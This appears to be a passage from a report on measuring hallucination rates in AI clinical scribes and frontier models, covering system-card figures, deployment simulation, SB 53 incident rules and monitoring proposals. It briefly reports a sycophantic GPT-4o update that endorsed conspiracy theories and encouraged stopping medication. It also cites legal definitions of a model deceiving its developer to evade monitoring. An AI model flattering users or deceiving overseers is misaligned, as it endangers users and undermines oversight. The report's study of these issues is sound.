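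Vendors may also argue that their tests are trade secrets. This is reasonable for prompts, training data and detection methods, but much less persuasive for a rate, a definition and a sample size, because a competitor could not learn from these how to build the product. Staff at Tortus published such figures for their own company's tool, even for configurations that performed badly.

A stronger argument for confidentiality is that people examine their errors more honestly in private. Radiologists submitted far more cases when their department stopped scoring them, and confidentiality rules protect RADPEER's reports. A hospital that had to publish every audit might choose a small sample, a lenient reviewer or a narrow definition of an error. It also has reason to fear lawsuits, because an audit that found false statements in signed notes could help a patient who sues.

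Published rates can mislead as well. A scribe may look worse than another only because it is used in noisier clinics, and vendors could lower their rates by leaving out anything doubtful.

### The case for outside measurement and publication

The main argument against letting vendors measure their own hallucination rates is conflict of interest. Pieces calculated the rate it used to sell its product, and Abridge built the benchmark for its own detector. Their figures may be correct, but a buyer has no way to check them. Vendors can also get a flattering rate without falsifying anything, because they choose the unit of measurement and the definition of a hallucination.

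The debate about vendors tends to overlook that hospitals also have a conflict of interest. A trust that has bought a scribe for thousands of staff will not welcome evidence that it should stop using the tool. Supply Ontario, a public agency with no product to sell, approved 20 scribes despite its own evaluators' comments.

The other benefit is comparability, because only a body that evaluates several products under the same conditions can tell a hospital which one makes fewer errors. Suppose such a body ran the same 400 recordings through 120 scribes, about the number in one market survey. Checking the notes at 15 minutes each would take clinicians roughly 12,000 hours, the equivalent of seven people working for a year. The results could distinguish a scribe that hallucinates in 11.5% of notes from one that does so in 18.5%, but not from one at 13%. Testing only the products that hospitals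 use would take far less time.

A central test of this kind would still measure one version on one set of recordings, and vendors might tune their products to it. Hospitals would need to keep sampling their own notes to detect drift. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree sells AI monitoring to the NHS, says the company has found that performance can change once a system is in routine use. Shuaib has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the 2023 Whisper update supports it.

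The public also has a claim to see the results. The Health Foundation held workshops with 78 people in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York in spring 2026, and accuracy was the participants' top priority for AI in healthcare. Patients cannot choose the AI scribe their doctor uses, and few of them can check its notes.

Publishing the draft rate but not the signed rate would ease much of the disagreement. The draft rate mainly reflects the product, and publishing it with omissions, by version and type of clinic, would expose no clinician. The signed rate also reflects how carefully named doctors read the drafts, so a hospital has good reason to keep it for training and improvement, as radiologists do with peer learning. Hospitals could draw the samples and check them against a common definition, then send only the counts to a national body that publishes the pooled result for each product.

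Hospitals could begin this without new legislation by writing it into their contracts. A buyer can require the vendor to keep recordings of sampled visits until reviewers finish, supply the unedited drafts, announce model updates in advance, and let the hospital share its counts. A small practice has little power to insist on such terms, but a national purchaser such as Infoway, or a group of trusts buying together, has much more.

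## What carries over to frontier models

Many clinical tools run on general-purpose language models from a few large developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The most capable of these, called frontier models, also power public chatbots and software used by banks, law firms and other businesses. Like hospitals, but on a much larger scale, their developers need to know how often a model makes false statements in daily use and whether an update has changed that rate.

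### Hallucination rates in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI publishes hallucination results in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. An AI judge with web access checked the factual claims in each response. OpenAI defined the hallucination rate as the share of claims with a minor or major error, and it separately gave the share of responses with at least one major error. The figures come from a chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

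| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

All four models are now old, but the figures are unusually complete. gpt-5-thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims per response, and 95.5% of its claims were correct, so 100 responses would contain about 34 wrong claims. Only about five of those 100 responses would have a major error, so most of the errors were probably minor. The chart does not show what share of responses had any error.

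OpenAI's definition of hallucination differs from the clinical one. Its judge checks whether a statement is true, while a reviewer of a scribe's note checks whether the recording supports it.

OpenAI had people assess the same claims as the judge, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. Where they disagreed, OpenAI found that the judge tended to identify more real errors than the people did. Even so, the 25% disagreement rate is more than five times the 4.5% error rate, so another judge could easily have produced a very different error rate. OpenAI does not report the judge's sensitivity or specificity, which readers would need in order to correct the error rate for the judge's mistakes.

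The choice of questions matters even more. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking had a hallucination rate of 40% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

Results from different cards are also hard to compare. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI again used prompts representative of real conversations and the same two units. Aigazine, a news site, reports that the new charts show GPT-5 Thinking at 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses. If that reading is right, the model's claim-level rate fell by three-quarters from the figure on its own card, while its response-level rate rose by half. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the judge or the way it counts claims. Comparing figures from different cards could therefore show a trend that has nothing to do with the models.

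### The move to conversations that users flagged

For more recent models, OpenAI has tested factual accuracy on conversations that users of earlier models flagged as containing errors. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says to expect much higher error rates on these conversations than in ordinary use, and warns against reading them as production hallucination rates.

Flagged conversations are spontaneous reports, so they share the weaknesses of the comments UCSF's physicians left in their scribe's app. A test set built from them also contains mistakes typical of the old models but not of the new one, because the public hasn't used the new model yet. A new model could therefore beat its predecessor on this test while making just as many errors of other kinds.

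The results for GPT-5.5 show how much it can matter whether errors are counted per claim or per response. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. The two figures differ because GPT-5.5 made more claims per response. Taken literally, the 23% is possible only if fewer than 82% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since 82% × 1.23 is more than 100%. OpenAI may instead have meant that errors fell by 23%.

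A relative reduction doesn't show the original hallucination rate. Peters reported in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that a faster version of the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on medical, legal and financial prompts. That could mean a fall from 40% to 19% or from 2% to about 1%.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its announcement gave an absolute hallucination rate, but the figure changed twice by the next day. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that Astra's rate was 4.2% at first, 2% by that evening, and 4.2% again the next day. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. An OpenAI spokesperson said most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", which is about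 as large as Astra's rate.

Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details" about the hallucination test, not even the number of test items. A rate of 4.2% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 2.8% to 6.3% with 500 items, but 3.8% to 4.6% with 10,000. A hospital board would likewise be unable to tell how precise an audit's rate was if the hospital didn't report the sample size.

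### Rehearsing a release on old conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes another method, deployment simulation, which comes closer to a random sample of real use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI randomly sampled past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. It replaced the final response in each conversation with a new one from GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI judge labelled the new responses, and OpenAI estimated how many of every 100,000 would have each kind of problem. It forecast, for example, that 8.6 responses per 100,000 would break its harassment policy.

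To test the method, OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real responses. For the group of problems that includes fabricated facts, the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. This error matters less when OpenAI compares two simulated models, because much of it should affect both. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation.

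OpenAI describes the rate of fabricated facts as very low, but warns that its judge is less precise for this category. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations had caused false alarms. If software deletes a name from the user's message, the judge may flag a response that correctly repeats the name as a fabrication. Hospitals that replace audio with pseudonymised transcripts could have the same problem.

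OpenAI has also sampled live responses. Before fully releasing GPT-5, it gave an early version to some users and measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, in a random sample of responses. The rate was 69% lower than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% lower among paying ones. A developer could measure hallucinations the same way and publish the absolute rate.

Anthropic's Clio groups similar conversations with the company's model, Claude, then has Claude label the groups, so that staff can study how people use the model without reading each chat. A developer could use such a system to find out how many people ask about drug doses, but would still have to check the answers to learn how often they are wrong.

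### What developers must report

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
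- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control over a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

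An ordinary false statement fits none of these definitions. Suppose an AI scribe built on a frontier model writes "Continue tacrolimus" when the doctor said to stop it, and the patient dies. The developer would apparently have nothing to report under SB 53, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it.

The developer has 15 days to report a qualifying incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents through a portal that Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes as confidential. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the state will publish an anonymised summary each year. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but not about hallucination rates. A state would need something like the consumer protection law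 that Texas used against Pieces to challenge false statements about those rates.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also concerns large-scale harm. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect in January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold for harm. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident can be a malfunction that, even indirectly, kills one person or seriously harms their health. The tacrolimus error could therefore qualify in Europe. But the developer would have to learn of the error before reporting it, and a hospital that finds a wrong instruction in a signed note may not know which company's model wrote it.

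### Public incident databases

Public databases accept a much wider range of events. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone, and the OECD runs a monitor that collects news stories about AI from around the world.

The OECD monitor's entry *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* shows the limits of this kind of record. It covers all 20 products together, without giving an error rate or naming any scribe. Software wrote both the summary and the explanation of why the event counts as an incident. The entry lists physical injury among the types of harm, although the errors the auditors counted came from simulated consultations.

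A database like this can alert a hospital to a problem it had not considered, but the hospital cannot use it to compare two products because the number of entries depends on what journalists choose to cover.

### Capability-based monitoring

*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes that hospitals monitor a model's skills instead of each tool separately. The paper argues that older medical AI, such as a program that predicts sepsis, learns from one population of patients and gets worse as that population changes, so a hospital has good reason to monitor each program separately. A general-purpose model was never trained for a particular hospital task. Its performance varies for other reasons, such as the wording of a prompt or the length of a record, and these can affect several tools at once.

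Kellogg and colleagues list eight groups of capabilities, including summarising, translating, extracting information and answering questions. A hospital would record which model and capabilities each tool uses, then combine the results from tools that share them.

They illustrate this with an imagined hospital that uses one model to summarise hospital stays, draft visit notes and write discharge instructions. Staff occasionally notice missing information in each, but too rarely for any one tool to cause concern. The hospital then combines the cases and finds that information goes missing when the input exceeds a certain length, so it shortens the input for all three tools.

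The statistical benefit of pooling can be large. Detecting a rise in omissions from 5% to 10% of documents takes about 430 documents per period, according to the sample-size formula for audits. If each of the three tools has 150 audited documents, only the pooled sample of 450 is large enough.

Pooling the results works only if the fault affects all three tools. If omissions double in one tool and stay the same in the others, the combined rate rises from 5% to just 6.7%. The hospital would need about 3,100 pooled documents to detect that rise, whereas 430 documents from the faulty tool alone would reveal the problem. A hospital should therefore check both the combined rate and each tool's own rate.

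Faults also arise outside the model. In *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one AI agent system in daily use, all four documented fabrications came from bad context that the surrounding software had given the model, such as old error messages. The paper therefore classes them as failures of the system. An AI scribe that copies a discontinued drug from an outdated chart has a similar fault. Another tool built on the same model might not have it, so Kellogg and colleagues advise hospitals to confirm that a failure comes from the model before applying one fix everywhere.

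For routine checks, they propose that AI judges screen large numbers of outputs and people review the ones the judges flag. They add that people must periodically recalibrate the judges. They would separately monitor the riskiest uses, such as a model that recommends treatment without a human check.

No trial has tested the proposal yet, and Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled the list of capabilities or the thresholds for action. Their most useful suggestion may be to extend the proposal across hospitals. Many institutions use the same few models, and they could share results without sharing patient data if they logged their use in the same way.

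### Aggregated individual reporting

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes that anyone who uses a particular AI system or is affected by it could report a bad experience with it. An administrator would combine the reports over time and act when they formed a pattern that it had defined as a reason for action. Dai and colleagues know of no such reporting system in mainstream use for AI.

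The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. A developer knows when it changed the model and can reverse the change, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them private. An outsider can apply public or legal pressure but sees little beyond the reports. A hospital that collects reports about its scribe is between the two, since it can change how staff use the tool and press the vendor to fix it.

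Users can find problems that a developer misses, as they did after an update to ChatGPT. In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update by 29 April. Social media served as a reporting system because thousands of people could see that others had the same complaint.

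Dai and colleagues argue that this was partly luck. Sycophantic answers were funny, alarming and easy to reproduce, so they spread. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed delusions during weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Those accounts reached national magazines but led to no comparable public response. The problem was harder to fix, and Dai and colleagues suspect that individual stories made the pattern easier to overlook. An invented but plausible sentence in a clinic letter is even less likely to go viral.

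Dai and colleagues also explain why collecting complaints is not enough. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in the combined data, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that has resulted. The US vaccine reporting system, by contrast, looks for side effects that appear unusually often. Later analysis of its reports helped show that heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination mainly affected younger men. A reporting system for AI would need similar details, such as the model version and the type of task, to find a fault that affects only some users.

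One method they describe tests the reports continuously and raises an alarm when one group reports harm too often, while limiting the risk of false alarms. It depends on the assumption that no group is vastly more willing to report than the others. The comments about UCSF's scribe would make that assumption harder to defend.

Dai and colleagues accept that reports are a flawed source. People may game the system, for example by flooding a product with bad reviews, or they may never use it. Outside projects also tend to run out of money. The proposal adds to a feedback button by having people decide in advance who will act and on what evidence.

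### Which clinical lessons hold

Developers can count uses more easily than medicines regulators can, because every request passes through the developer's computers or those of a company that hosts the model. They can therefore sample responses at random and report a rate per response. But they don't have permission to read every user's data. OpenAI's simulation left out users who had not let the company use their data, and many of those users probably handle confidential material.

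Severity ratings carry over too, and OpenAI already separates major from minor errors. But while a hospital's reviewer knows who the patient is, a chatbot's developer may not know whether a question about a drug's maximum dose came from a student or from someone about to take the drug. The same false answer could be harmless in the first case and fatal in the second. A cautious developer would rate the answer by its worst plausible use.

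Outsiders can also sample responses independently, but they need access to conversations. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) used real chats and found hallucination rates of 60% for questions about mathematics and about dates, the two worst topics. Those chats were with older models, and current models are much better at mathematics. A developer could give outside reviewers a random, de-identified sample of recent responses and let them publish the number of hallucinations they find, with a margin of error.

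The clinical definition of a hallucination depends on a recorded source, and many chatbot answers have none. If someone asks a model about a historical event and it answers from memory, a reviewer can only check the claim against outside sources, which may conflict. The definition works well when a user asks for a summary of a document, or when a business has its assistant answer from approved files.

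*K-FinHallu* (2026) gives an example from finance. People assessed 2,265 responses from a deployed assistant that retrieves documents before answering and flagged 960 as errors of some kind. Experts inspected 434 of those and confirmed 224 (51.6%) as hallucinations. Applying that share to all 960 gives an estimated hallucination rate of 21.9% across the 2,265 responses. The estimate assumes that the 434 were typical of the flagged responses and that the first assessors missed no hallucinations in the other 1,305. Checking a random sample of those 1,305 would have tested the second assumption.

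Chatbots rarely have a reviewer like the clinician who signs a note. People often ask a chatbot about things they do not know, so they have difficulty recognizing a false answer. There is also no signed version to compare with the draft, so nobody can measure how many errors survive review, and the error rate in the draft is the rate that reaches the user. Businesses can restore some of this protection by having a qualified employee approve important output, but they would then have to test whether that employee catches errors, as hospitals should with clinicians.

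A scribe also has a fixed purpose, while a chatbot's uses keep changing. Suppose a model gets 60% of date questions wrong and 20% of everything else. If date questions grow from 5% to 15% of its traffic, its overall error rate rises from 22% to 26% even though the model hasn't changed. Hospitals deal with a changing mix of visits by sampling each type separately and weighting the results. Developers could do the same, using a system like Clio to define the groups and keeping the weights fixed from one release to the next.

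### One update, many clinical tools

Because so many tools share a model, a developer that updates its model can change the notes at hospitals it has never dealt with. The scribe's vendor may not know about the update, or may know and not tell the hospital. Kellogg and colleagues warn that it may not always be clear when a vendor has updated a model's weights.

Developers often let business customers stay on a fixed version of a model for a time, so a vendor can test the next version before switching. Hospitals usually can't tell whether the vendor did this testing.

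SB 53 offers limited help. Developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, but they can wait until the day of release, and smaller updates don't require one. The report must list the model's intended uses and, for large developers, summarise catastrophic risk assessments. It does not have to include a hallucination rate or identify the clinical tools that use the model.

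A monthly audit could easily miss a short-lived fault. The faulty GPT-4o update lasted about a week. If a similar update doubled a scribe's hallucination rate from 11.5% to 23% for one week in four, the monthly rate would rise only to about 14.4%, an increase that an audit of 100 notes would almost certainly miss.

Analysts could also miss a fault in pooled reports if they compared each scribe only with its rivals. When a model update adds the same fault to every scribe built on that model, wrong-dose reports rise for all of them together, and each scribe's proportional reporting ratio may barely change. Analysts would have to group the reports by underlying model, which would require vendors to disclose which model and version wrote each note.

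Hospitals could also use OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations. With patients' consent, a hospital or group of hospitals could keep a few hundred recordings of visits and have the vendor run them through each new version of the tool before it goes live. Reviewers would compare the old and new drafts for the same visits, so differences in patients or clinicians could not explain a change in the error rate. Reviewers would still need to sample new notes after the version goes live.
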